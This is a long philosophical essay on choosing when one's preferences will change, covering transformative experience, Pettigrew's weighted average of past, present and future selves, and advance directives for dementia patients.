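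This is a serious objection. Suppose Erik does not care at all what happens to him at ninety. Then the second premise gives him no reason to save for old age, however poor and miserable he will be. A defender can reply that Erik's desires are strange but he is not irrational, though that is hard to accept.

Present preferences seem to deserve more authority in a case Parfit describes in *Later selves and moral principles*. A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think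 of him as no longer existing.

People also ask friends not to give them cigarettes, even if they later ask for them. But as Parfit points out, addiction clouds a smoker's judgement, while the older nobleman may be thinking clearly. The three premises support the young man, because he wants the peasants to have the land and the document is a way to achieve that. If only later preferences counted, he should keep the land, because he expects to want it when he is older.

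The same premises support the older man when he asks his wife to release him, because by then his present preferences have changed. The view supports whichever self is choosing, so the wife can't use it to decide which of them to side with. Parfit suggests that she may see her promise as one made to the young man, from which her middle-aged husband cannot release her. On Parfit's account, the links of memory, character and intention between the two men have weakened, so it can be natural to speak of them as successive selves, much as we speak of medieval and post-imperial England as successive nations.

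The later self should choose the ice cream, but the earlier one may give away the land. In an earlier blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew suggests that the difference depends on whether the person regards her later preference as a mistake. Nobody regards a taste for chocolate that way, but people may reject political views they expect to hold later. Suppose someone expects her politics to drift from liberal to illiberal over 20 years and can choose now her country's immigration policy at the end of that time. Pettigrew thinks she should choose a liberal policy, because she rejects the views she will come to hold.

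A change of values is not always for the worse. If the nobleman expects to change his mind because he will learn that dividing the estate would leave the peasants hungry, he should leave himself free to act on what he learns. In other cases, neither preference is mistaken, but more than taste is at stake. The same blog post gives the example of someone who can accept a dream job abroad that starts in 20 years and would end a new friendship. She now prefers the job, but by then she will care more about the friend. Pettigrew thinks both preferences count, and that the friendship counts for more the longer she will value it so highly.

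### The case for the self who lives with the result

Defenders of later preferences assume that a prudent choice makes a person's life go as well as possible for her, and that each part of her life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the preferences she has at the time. If so, she should judge an outcome by the preferences she will have when she lives with it. This explains why the person should order chocolate for Friday, and it gives Erik a reason to save for old age even if he doesn't care about it yet.

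Later preferences need not be the only ones that count. *Prudence* (Bricker, 1980) describes a prudent life as one in which the person always acts to coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires as well as possible.

A pill that makes people content with very little poses a problem for the assumption that satisfying a person's preferences at the time is enough to make her life go well. A woman might care about her friends, her work and playing the cello, and have a life that satisfies these wants fairly well. After taking the pill, she would want only a warm room and enough to eat, and she would have both every day, with no false beliefs or regrets. If all that matters is how far her life satisfies the preferences she has at the time, she should take the pill, which seems plainly wrong.

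A defender can reply that the strength of a preference matters too. Fully satisfying a mild wish for a warm room may do less for her than half satisfying a passion for music. But this reply fails if a stronger pill would make her love the warm room as much as she now loves her friends. Anyone who still thinks she should refuse the stronger pill must either give her present preferences some authority or hold that friendship and music are good for her whether or not she wants them.

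Pettigrew similarly worries that judging each moment of a life by the preferences of that moment makes it too easy to choose to change one's preferences. Learning to like broccoli is harmless because it adds a pleasure and takes away nothing else the person cares about, but the pill would make the woman stop caring about her friends.

Adaptive preferences, which people form because they lack better options, raise this problem even when no pill changes what people want. Suppose a girl wants to be an engineer, but no college in her country admits women. By forty she runs a weaving workshop and would not swap it for an engineering job. Her contentment is poor evidence that the ban did her no harm, because she might have adapted as well to a much greater loss. Anyone deciding whether to lift the ban should therefore not treat the contentment of women like her as a reason to keep it.

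But the weaver may still be right to keep the workshop. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be objectionable from one point in a person's life and unobjectionable from another. If an experience has transformed someone, what she now prefers may be better for her as she is now than what she would otherwise have wanted. So the weaver's case is a reason to let girls study engineering, but not a reason to make her retrain.

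People can also easily mistake other preferences for adaptive ones. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects the view that deaf people who are glad to be deaf prefer a worse life only because they cannot escape it.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with someone choosing between working on a paper tonight and going to a film. She knows that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she concludes that she should. That seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old considering having a baby can reason the same way. She will love the child and be glad she had it, so she concludes that she should conceive now.

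Both arguments seem to rely on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later have a reasonable preference for it and that she will be no worse at judging the matter then. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given question doesn't change. Harman argues that preferences have no such fixed aim, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves.

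The young mother may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited. She still prefers that her child exists, and Harman considers this reasonable because she loves the child. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she does not yet have this reason. Her later gladness is not evidence that she chose well, because it comes from an attachment that the choice itself created.

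A simpler objection seems to be that the girl will be glad whatever she does, because if she waits, she will love the child she has later and be glad she waited. Harman agrees that this reveals a problem but thinks it doesn't fully explain what is wrong. People who expect to be glad either way tend to conclude that both options are reasonable, but having a baby at fourteen is not reasonable.

Asking which choice would make a person gladder doesn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would make Mary and the other four considerably worse off. But she would love that child, and would be more intensely glad to have had it than she would ever be to have chosen prudently.

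Harman's other main example, about parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, is more controversial. It relies on the assumption that they should prefer the implant, while the argument about the fourteen-year-old does not.

Later gladness is good evidence for a choice when it comes from the choice's merits. For example, the writer will be glad to have worked on the paper because doing so was better than going to the film. According to Harman, gladness is not good evidence if it would be unreasonable, rest on misleading information or come from love for someone. The same is true if the person will be glad only because she can no longer identify with who she would otherwise have been. This may apply to the finance student, who after ten years in the job may be glad she did not become a teacher because she can no longer imagine caring about teaching.

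Harman claims only that gladness can be evidence that a choice is right. Someone who thinks a life goes well when it satisfies the person's desires would add that satisfying later desires helps make the choice right. They can still tell the fourteen-year-old to wait if they count all the desires she will have as a young mother, including those for education, money and sleep, and not only her wish that her child exist.

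### Choosing what one cannot imagine

In the cases so far, the person knows roughly what she will want later. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that she cannot know this for some of the most important choices. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. All her friends and relatives have done it, and they tell her it is fabulous and has given them new senses. When she asks for details, they say no human can understand what it is like.

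A transformative experience changes what a person values, and she cannot know beforehand what it will be like. Becoming a vampire would be one example, and Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that having a first child is usually another. To explain what the person doesn't know, Paul uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the scientific facts about colour but has never seen any. Until she sees red, she doesn't know what it is like, and Paul adds that she also doesn't know whether it will delight or frighten her.

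Suppose a woman wants to base her decision about parenthood on what it would be like for her to have a child. To do this rationally, she must give each outcome at least a rough value. Paul claims that she cannot know what having a child is like until she has one, and that without this knowledge she cannot give that outcome even a rough value. If both claims are true, she cannot rationally choose on this basis either to have a child or to remain childless.

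She could still have other good reasons. A queen can rationally decide to have a child because her country needs an heir, an example that McQueen (2017) repeats in *Choosing to be changed*.

Paul also argues that rules for choosing under ignorance do not help. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can order the dish whose worst version would be least bad, but only because she has some idea how unpleasant a poor steak or chewy seafood would be. Someone who has never eaten anything like Vegemite, the Australian spread, cannot compare it with marmalade in this way, because even if she considers that it might be disgusting, she doesn't know how disgusting it would be.

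As McQueen explains, Paul's solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. The woman cannot know how good or bad parenthood would be for her, but she can know whether she wants to find out what it is like and who she would become. She can rationally choose to have a child if she wants this for its own sake, or choose not to if she would rather not find out.

Most of Paul's critics reject one or both of the claims about what the woman cannot know. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) quotes a summary in which Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy call having a child "a leap of faith", and maintains that people can decide rationally whether to try for one. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is impossible to imagine and argues that, even if it were, a woman could rely on what others say about its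 value. Similarly, a traveller may have no idea how Vegemite tastes but learn that most people with tastes like hers dislike it.

In *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, Sharadin argues that a person can form reasonable expectations about what an experience will be like. What it is like depends on other facts about the experience and on what that person is like, and the person can learn these facts in advance.

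Pettigrew treats uncertainty about utilities like any other uncertainty. Suppose a woman learns from parents similar to her that she has a 30 percent chance of valuing parenthood at 1 and a 70 percent chance of valuing it at 6. The expected value of parenthood is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.5. If she would value a childless life at 4, she should have a child.

In a comment on Pettigrew's post, Paul objects that people care about imagining their possible futures and choosing the one that fits who they are, and that this way of preserving decision theory gives that up. That may be a real loss, but it doesn't show that the person choosing cannot do so rationally, which was the original complaint.

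Parents may also give biased advice. Harman considers the objection that parents will think about how glad they are that their children exist, without realising that this gladness is reasonable even if parenthood was not the better choice. The vampires' enthusiasm may be unreliable for a similar reason. A woman who is unsure about having a child would probably learn more by asking parents about their sleep, work and friendships than by asking whether they are glad they had children.

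The 2022 meta-analysis *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* found that people mispredicted their happiness at about the same rate whether or not an experience was transformative. This counts against Paul's claim that imagination fails in a special way for transformative experiences, although happiness ratings capture only part of what an experience is like.

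McQueen accepts that Paul has found a real problem but thinks that discovery is often a poor reason to choose a transformative experience. McQueen's example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. McQueen argues that Julia's values and commitments can give her a reason to go, whatever the experience turns out to be like. A decision that affects other people also needs reasons that they could accept, and a parent's curiosity is a weak reason to give a child. The wish for discovery also does little to help someone choose between transformative experiences, because even a prison sentence would reveal something new.

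### Deciding which self to create

If a choice will change what someone wants, she may regret whichever option she takes. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines a person who will prefer being single if she marries and will prefer being married if she stays single. The illustrative numbers below show how she would rate each life.

| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
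| Her ratings if she marries | +2 | +5 |
| Her ratings if she stays single | +4 | −3 |

Whichever life she chooses, she will think the other would have been better. Bykvist's solution is to count only how she feels about a life while she is leading it. That leaves +2 for marriage and −3 for staying single, so she should marry, even though she will then wish she were single. This comparison assumes that both selves rate their lives on the same scale.

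In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that such cases threaten to make two popular ideas incoherent. One is that a person's preferences determine which of two lives is better for her, and the other is that her desires determine whether a life is good for her. In the example, she would rate married life positively while leading it and single life negatively while leading it, which suggests that married life is good for her and single life is bad. But if she marries, she will prefer single life, so the first idea implies that the bad life is better for her than the good one.

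Dennis McKerlie, in a 2007 comment on Bykvist's article, agrees with the solution in its broadest form. When a choice will create one of two possible selves, and their preferences conflict over that choice, McKerlie thinks the prudent choice is to create the self with the higher level of well-being. This leaves open what well-being consists of. If it includes friendship and music whether or not a person wants them, McKerlie's version gives her a reason to refuse even the stronger contentment pill. Bykvist's test, taken on its own, would favour the pill if she would feel better about her life after taking it.

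Under Bykvist's test, Aneri compares 7.5 for a life in the police with 7 for a life in conservation, so she should join the police, although she now thinks conservation would be much better. Her present view of police work does not count, because her values would be different by the time she was doing the job.

Paul and Pettigrew disagreed about a similar result in the comments on Pettigrew's post. They considered a woman who is happily childless and does not want to be a parent, but who, if she had a child, would value parenthood twice as much as she now values her childless life. Pettigrew thought she should have the child. Paul objected that, on his view, being rational would require her to replace herself with someone she does not want to become.

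## Combining the preferences of past, present and future selves

Aneri should choose conservation if only her present values count, and the police if she judges each job by the values she would have while doing it. Pettigrew thinks both sets of values should count. On his theory, a person chooses on behalf of a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and scores each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities those selves give it. In a 2021 blog post, Pettigrew compares the present self to someone who makes the group's decisions for a while and then passes that power on.

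### The weighted average

The theory keeps the usual formula for expected utility but replaces the single utility function with a combined one:

U(a, s) = w₁U₁(a, s) + w₂U₂(a, s) + … + wₙUₙ(a, s)

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the utility functions the person has at different times if she performs act a and the world is in state s. The weights w₁ to wₙ set how much each self counts. None is negative, and they add up to 1.

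Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child, and only her present self and one later self matter. They score life with a child and life without one as follows.

| | Present self | Later self in that life |
|---|---|---|
| Parenthood | 4 | 12 |
| Childlessness | 10 | 9 |

If her present self has weight w and her later self has weight 1 − w, parenthood scores 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w, and childlessness scores 10w + 9(1 − w) = 9 + w. Childlessness scores higher if w is more than 1/3. The weight w is 1 if only her present preferences count, and 0 under Bykvist's test, which counts only how she feels about a life while leading it.

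When a later score is uncertain, we use its expected value. If there is a one in eight chance that having a child would leave her values unchanged, the later score for parenthood is 12 with probability 7/8 and 4 with probability 1/8, so its expected value is 11. Childlessness then scores higher if w is more than 1/4.

### Why utilities, and why an average

She could instead combine her selves' rankings, as an election combines those of voters. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of doing this can always meet three conditions. The group must prefer A to B if every member does, no single member may always get their way, and the group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how the members rank those two. Pettigrew would give up the last condition, because the number of options someone places between A and B is some evidence of how strongly she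 prefers one to the other. But a ranking with childlessness first looks the same whether the woman mildly prefers it or dreads having children, so a method that uses only rankings ignores information she has.

Another possibility is to calculate each self's expected utility for each option, using that self's own beliefs, and average the results. But selves can agree on a choice for conflicting reasons. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni can stay at home, which is worth 0 to both, or see a film called *Washington*. If it is a biography of the president, it is worth 3 to Maura and −5 to Noni. If it is a political drama, these values are reversed. Each is 75 percent sure that it is the kind she likes, so each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 and wants to go. But the average of their utilities will be −1 whichever kind of film it is.

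Pettigrew therefore averages utilities before bringing in any probabilities. Matthias Hild pointed out that with methods of this type, the recommendation can depend on how finely outcomes are described. If Maura and Noni describe the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", each gives it a utility of 1 and the average favours going. If they list the two kinds of film separately, the average favours staying at home. The remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to cover everything any of the selves will ever care about. That removes the ambiguity in principle, but a woman who is thinking of having a child can hardly list everything she will care about in twenty years.

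In Pettigrew's account, the person deciding bases her probabilities only on her present beliefs, after taking account of what she can learn from her past beliefs and the ones she expects to have. He argues that all her selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can complain if she uses her best current estimate. Her selves share no such aim for their utilities, so leaving out one self's values would be unfair to that self.

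The argument for combining utilities by weighted average is that the combined scores should be no further from each self's scores than they have to be. If two selves score an outcome at 4 and 8, a combined score of 10 is further from both than 8 is. Pettigrew proves that, for scores over many outcomes, any combined set that is not a weighted average of the selves' sets can be replaced by one that is closer to all of them. The proof uses ordinary straight-line distance, so it will not convince someone who thinks another measure suits values better. It also doesn't help with choosing the weights, since every score from 4 to 8 in the example is a weighted average.

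### Using one utility function instead

A simpler way to deal with changing values would be to find a single utility function that applies throughout a person's life. Pettigrew considers three versions of this idea and rejects them all.

One version holds that what people fundamentally value never changes. This works for someone choosing ice cream flavours, who always wants to enjoy what she eats. It is harder to say what Aneri would value throughout a career in the police. The best candidate is getting whatever she prefers at the time, which means judging each moment of her life by the preferences she has then.

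Pettigrew objects to this view with the case of Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While writing it, she would care a lot about having finished a novel and very little about the work itself. Once it was finished, she would no longer care. She would never have what she wanted at the time she wanted it, so the view implies that she should not start. Yet it seems rational to work towards something one values, even if one will value it less afterwards. The view can avoid this result if each of Chinara's selves scores her whole life and not only its own moment. But as Pettigrew points out, the view then becomes a version of the weighted average in which all selves count equally.

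Another version relies on second-order preferences. Suppose someone would rather remain childless but wishes he wanted to be a parent. On this view he should adopt a child, because that would bring his preferences into line with the ones he wants to have. Pettigrew replies that second-order preferences can change too. Whether the man becomes a parent or stays childless, he may come to approve of wanting the life he has. He would then need a third-order preference to decide between these second-order preferences, and that could change as well.

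Pettigrew also sees no reason why the second-order preference should take priority. A man who enjoys reality television but wishes he preferred Handel can resolve the conflict by learning to like Handel, or by deciding that the wish was snobbish and giving it up.

David Strohmaier (2021), reviewing the book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, suggests that this view deserves more than the three pages it gets, especially since higher-order utilities return in a later chapter. Second-order preferences could still help to set the weights, even though the objections show that they can't settle every case. The finance student might give little weight to a later self who cares mainly about money because she disapproves of becoming that person, while the expectant father might give a lot of weight to the self who wants to spend his evenings at home.

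The last version treats values as beliefs about what is objectively valuable. Effie, who is 20, is deciding whether to join the army. She thinks there is an equal chance that a soldier's life is really worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5, the same as civilian life. By 30 she will be 90 percent sure of one answer or the other, and will value a soldier's life at 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these are equally likely, so the value she expects to give it later is also 5, and her present and later selves don't conflict.

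A person's present and future preferences can conflict if she knows in advance how her values will change. She then has to ask whether the change would come from learning something. For example, someone who has just taken magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be convinced he is floating in space, but this gives him no reason to believe it now.

Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively better than others. The destruction of the world, for example, would be worse than a scratched finger. But this solution works in every case only if there is also a fact about whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and exactly how much better, which is hard to believe. Someone who rejects that claim can still think that a few changes of value, such as becoming cruel, are simply for the worse.

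### Comparing one self's scores with another's

The woman's utilities also need to be on the same scale for each of her selves. To measure a person's utilities at one time, an investigator can score her worst outcome at 0 and her best at 20. If she finds childlessness as good as an even chance of the best or the worst outcome, it scores 10. But the investigator could instead have scored the best outcome at 40, and childlessness would then score 20. Both scales describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

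This freedom is harmless when only one self counts. But suppose the investigator doubles the scale for both later selves, so that parenthood scores 24 and childlessness 18. Those selves' preferences haven't changed, but parenthood now scores 4w + 24(1 − w) = 24 − 20w overall and childlessness scores 10w + 18(1 − w) = 18 − 8w, so childlessness wins only if w is more than 1/2. If the woman gives her present self a weight of 0.4, she should stay childless on the original numbers and have a child on the doubled ones.

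The zero point of each self's scale also matters. In an ordinary group with fixed members, adding 5 to all of one member's scores raises every option equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. But the later parent and the later childless woman are different selves, and only one of them will exist. Adding 5 to the childless woman's scores raises the score for childlessness to 14 − 4w, which is higher than the original 12 − 8w for parenthood whatever the weights are.

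One way to put different selves' utilities on a common scale is to give each self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that a man who kept imagining worse tortures would then raise his utility for lemon ice cream, because it would be further from the bottom of his scale. The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people's utilities by imagining being each person in each situation. But a later self is hardest to imagine in the cases where the comparison matters most, such as becoming a parent.

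A third approach looks for things a person values equally before and after the change. Aneri may enjoy chocolate ice cream just as much after she joins the police. But a utility covers everything an outcome involves. Once she has joined, any future in which she eats chocolate ice cream is also one in which she is a police officer, and she now values being an officer more than she did before.

Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences. Suppose the woman's present self would score childlessness at only 2 if she lost her close friends, so her friends add 8 to that score. If she judges that having a child would raise the value of parenthood to her by exactly as much as her friends add now, then the later parent's score for parenthood is 4 + 8 = 12, not 24. A second comparison, about another outcome, fixes the rest of the later parent's scale. She then has to do the same for the later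 childless self.

Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such comparisons. Someone who has already been through the change is best placed to make them, but the woman needs the answer beforehand. She could ask parents how much their values changed. However, the students Molouki and colleagues followed remembered changing less than their earlier ratings showed, so parents might underestimate the change too. If they led her to expect a later score of 10 for parenthood instead of 12, childlessness would score higher whenever w was more than 1/7, not 1/3.

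### Whether distant selves count for less

Most people would rather have a treat sooner than later. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates suggests this is like an optical illusion, since a pleasure doesn't get smaller by being further away. The preference is partly sensible because people may die before the treat arrives, but the risk most people perceive is too small to explain all of it.

Parfit defended caring less about distant selves on different grounds, because links such as shared memories and values usually weaken over time. Pettigrew uses this idea to set the weights, giving more to selves more closely connected to the present one. Someone about to change greatly may therefore give less weight to her self next year than someone who will change little gives to her self in ten years.

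The weights can also differ between possible futures. For example, the woman might give her present and later selves equal weight if she stays childless, but give her later self only 0.3 if she becomes a parent, because that self's values would be less like her own. Childlessness then scores 9.5, and parenthood scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4, compared with 8 under equal weights. This partly answers Paul's complaint that a rational woman might have to replace herself with someone she does not want to become.

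But giving less weight to selves unlike the present one makes it harder to justify any change that a person would appreciate more afterwards than she does now. A selfish man could use this weighting to reject a job that would make him more generous. Pettigrew wants people to be able to give up their present values, so the weights can't depend on similarity alone.

### Whether past selves count at all

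When Parfit was young, he wanted above all to be a poet. He later asked whether this gave him a reason to write poems after he had lost the desire. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought such past desires should have no weight. One possible counterexample is Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always wanted to face death without religion, but who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. If only present and future values count, it seems he should call one, which many people find hard to accept.

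Pettigrew doesn't think this case refutes Brandt, because Bill's values may not have changed. Bill may be tempted to act against them, like someone who reaches for a chocolate while still caring more about his health. Brenda, by contrast, converts after standing for days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, when she expects to live for many more years. She is then fatally injured on her way home. It seems fine for her to call a priest, although she was an atheist for most of her life.

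Pettigrew's own argument for counting past selves begins with an example about two people. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped she would go to university. The grandmother has died, and Roshni is leaning slightly against going. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let her grandmother's wish decide the matter. Pettigrew goes further and proposes the Beneficiary Principle, under which someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by another person is obliged to give that person's preferences some weight. The greater the sacrifice, the more weight those preferences should get.

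Pettigrew thinks the same principle applies within one life. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician. She missed evenings with her friends to practise, and to do her schoolwork because she might need another way to earn a living. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to study physics. Her earlier selves' efforts helped her get a university place, so he thinks she owes it to them to give their love of music some weight when friends ask her to join a band.

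The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to similar principles by arguing that nobody can throw a book into your house and then demand payment for it. Pettigrew replies that an obligation can exist even if nobody has the right to enforce it, and that people have some obligations they never agreed to, such as helping a drowning child.

The definition of a sacrifice raises a more serious difficulty. To prevent people from doing favours in order to put others in their debt, Pettigrew excludes actions whose purpose, if achieved, would repay the person who made the effort. If Roshni's grandmother taught her so that she would go to university, that was an investment and creates no obligation. It was a sacrifice only if her grandmother wanted Roshni to be free to choose. But Blandine practised because she wanted to be a musician, which looks like an investment. Pettigrew avoids this problem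 by supposing that Blandine's earlier selves wanted to leave her in a good position to choose. Few people pursue an ambition for that reason, so the principle probably gives weight to fewer past selves than it first seems to.

### Paying to change one's mind

People who give more weight to whichever self is choosing may pay to make a choice and later pay to undo it. In an example from Pettigrew's book, a pension scheme offers to give part of Fernando's pension to charity. He approves now, but expects that after he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets.

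Suppose his working self scores the charity at 10 and the portraits at 4, his retired self scores them the other way round, and whichever self is choosing gets a weight of 0.7. While he is working, the charity scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and the portraits 5.8, so he pays £50 to join the scheme. When he retires, the scores reverse and he pays another £50 to leave, which puts him back where he started but £100 poorer.

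He would avoid this loss if each self kept the same weight throughout his life. But then the retired Fernando would have to give a weight of 0.7 to values he no longer holds. Weights based on connection to the present self will usually shift as he changes. Arif Ahmed argued in 2018 that people who discount the future as Parfit recommends can be exploited in this way and are therefore irrational.

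Pettigrew agrees that they are usually exploitable but denies that this makes them irrational. The comparison with a group offers some support. If one government builds a tramway and the next removes it, the country has wasted money, but each government may have acted sensibly by its own values. Fernando has an advantage over a country because he can foresee his own change of mind. If he plans consistently, in Strotz's sense, he won't pay for a choice he expects to undo. But he may still pay for one he can't undo, such as the binding scheme in Pettigrew's version.

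Selves can also disagree about the past. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), an economics paper, treats a person's selves as a group, each with preferences about her whole life, including past years. She may wish she had saved more in earlier years but agree with her earlier self about how much to save now. A constant discount rate does not remove this disagreement. If she gives next year 0.8 times the weight of this year, she and next year's self will agree about everything only if that self gives the year just past 1.25 times the weight of the current one, and hardly anyone cares more about past pleasures than present ones. Because nobody can change the past, a person's choices reveal only part of what each self prefers.

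### What the chooser still has to decide

*Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri 2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance. Rationality requires only that the weights on a person's past, present and future selves add up to 1, so Fernando can rationally join the pension scheme or refuse. To support Pettigrew's view that he should join, one has to add that he is more closely connected to his present self than to his retired one.

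Burri then imagines Fernanda, whose values will change in the opposite direction. She wants the portraits now but will prefer the charity when she retires. If she weights her selves only by their similarity to her present self, she should choose the portraits. Yet it seems reasonable for her to give her retired self more weight because that self's values are morally better. The theory allows this but doesn't specify how to balance moral improvement against similarity. Burri still recommends the book to people looking for practical guidance, and doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

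In the 2021 post, Pettigrew says the limits on the weights are closer to moral duties than to rules of rationality. People must give some weight to their future selves, because present choices affect those selves, and to past selves whose sacrifices they are indebted to. Within those limits, they may choose the weights. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew also considers what changing values mean for autonomy. Pettigrew has also used the weighted average to ask when it is legitimate to nudge someone into a choice that will change their values.

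If the woman deciding about a child trusts her numbers, she only has to decide whether her present self should get more than a third of the weight, not exactly how much. At equal weights, childlessness wins by 9.5 to 8. On the doubled scale, however, equal weights give a tie at 14, so she would have to settle how strongly her later selves would feel before she could rely on the answer.

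## Deciding for another person whose preferences will change

Pettigrew lets a person choose, within limits, how much weight each of her selves gets. A doctor, a relative or a government deciding for her has no obvious right to choose those weights. The argument for following present preferences doesn't help much either, because it supports following the preferences of whichever self is choosing, and here someone else is choosing.

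An adviser, meaning a person or institution that recommends or acts on someone's behalf over time, can ask for consent, but this may not settle which preferences to serve. The Russian nobleman agreed in advance that his wife should refuse him. If he later begged her to relent, she would still have to decide which request to honour. An adviser may also cause a person's preferences to change. If a careers office talks a student into finance and she comes to love money, her later thanks are poor evidence that its advice was good.

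### Advance directives and dementia

In an advance directive, someone sets out what medical treatment she wants if she later becomes unable to decide. Dementia is a hard case because the patient may still have wishes, and they may conflict with what she signed.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) asks why we should respect a decision that we think will harm the person making it. He prefers the view that a right to decide lets people shape their lives by their own values, which is why a patient may refuse a life-saving amputation if he would rather die than live without his legs. Dworkin finds it inadequate to answer that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let people do what they themselves think is bad for them, as many smokers do.

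On Dworkin's view, a healthy person's instructions about dementia carry a lot of weight, because she is deciding what kind of life she will have led. They would carry little if the right to decide depended on knowing one's own interests, since she has never had dementia and her wants will probably change. Dworkin thinks a person with serious dementia can no longer shape her life by a coherent set of values, so her present wishes lack the authority of her earlier instructions. She still has a right to have others act in her best interests.

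Dworkin supports this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document telling doctors not to give him a blood transfusion, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while thinking clearly, Dworkin believes doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident that made him need blood also left him temporarily deranged, and he would be appalled on recovering, Dworkin thinks they should withhold the transfusion even if he asks for it. He would regret the transfusion in both cases, so Dworkin concludes that what matters is whether he is capable of changing his mind when he asks.

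The example doesn't fully settle what to do about dementia. The deranged man lacks capacity and would regret the transfusion once he recovered, whereas someone with advanced dementia will never recover to regret being treated. Refusing a patient's plea may be justified only if the patient both lacks capacity and would later regret the treatment.

Dworkin accepts that his argument has "austere consequences". If a patient with dementia pleads for life-prolonging treatment that she once refused in writing, doctors must withhold it to respect her autonomy. They may have other good reasons to treat her, such as humanity, but doing so would violate her autonomy. The argument applies only if she actually decided what should happen in her present situation, which most people with dementia never did. It also assumes that she is still the same person, because otherwise her refusal would be one person's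 order about another's treatment.

Dworkin later discussed Margo, a cheerful woman with Alzheimer's disease. He imagined that she had signed a refusal of life-saving treatment before developing the disease, and that she then caught pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure. He distinguished her experiential interests, such as enjoying a game of golf, from her critical interests, which concern what makes her whole life good. He thought doctors should follow the refusal and, according to *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*, considered ignoring it the greater cruelty.

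The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues instead for treating Margo according to her current interests. Margo enjoys her life, and antibiotics would prolong it. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* notes that much of Dresser's objection concerns Dworkin's distinction between the two kinds of interest. Dresser doubts that most people care so much about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many take life as it comes. People also sign directives without knowing what dementia will be like for them, and they can't revise those directives once they have it.

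In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska rejects Dworkin's premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Some of them may still value things, not merely enjoy them, even if they need help to act on those values. If so, the conflict may be between two sets of values rather than between values and comfort.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, treats the patient with dementia as a later one of the selves that make up a person, and just as much that person as the earlier ones. The earlier selves may still have a claim on her. If they worked and saved to leave an estate to their family, she may owe it to them not to leave everything to a charity she has just heard about. It is harder to find such an obligation if a lifelong vegetarian now asks for meat. Her earlier selves may have given up some pleasure, but it is not obvious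 that this obliges her to do the same.

Preferences depend on both values and beliefs about what will happen. Pettigrew thinks dementia makes the beliefs less reliable but does not make the values less legitimate. A carer should therefore help the person understand the consequences of a choice, for example by explaining what a gift to the charity would leave for the family, but be slow to impose other aims. Carers work this way at a club for adults with cognitive disabilities that Pettigrew has helped to run for twenty years, and nobody there compares the members with an earlier self who had no disability.

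On this approach, the vegetarian should probably get her meat. Margo's case is less clear because the weights haven't been settled, but her earlier self's refusal doesn't seem to involve a sacrifice that she now has to make up for.

### How stable treatment wishes are

Dworkin's argument requires that the patient did not change her mind while she was still competent. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* that policies promoting directives also assume people's wishes stay the same even when their health changes.

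*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Among the better studies, each additional interview was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed.

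Some of that rise could come from unreliable answers. Suppose nobody's wishes change, but at each interview a patient has a 10 percent chance of giving the opposite of her usual answer. Two interviews would then show a change in 18 percent of patients, and five interviews in 41 percent.

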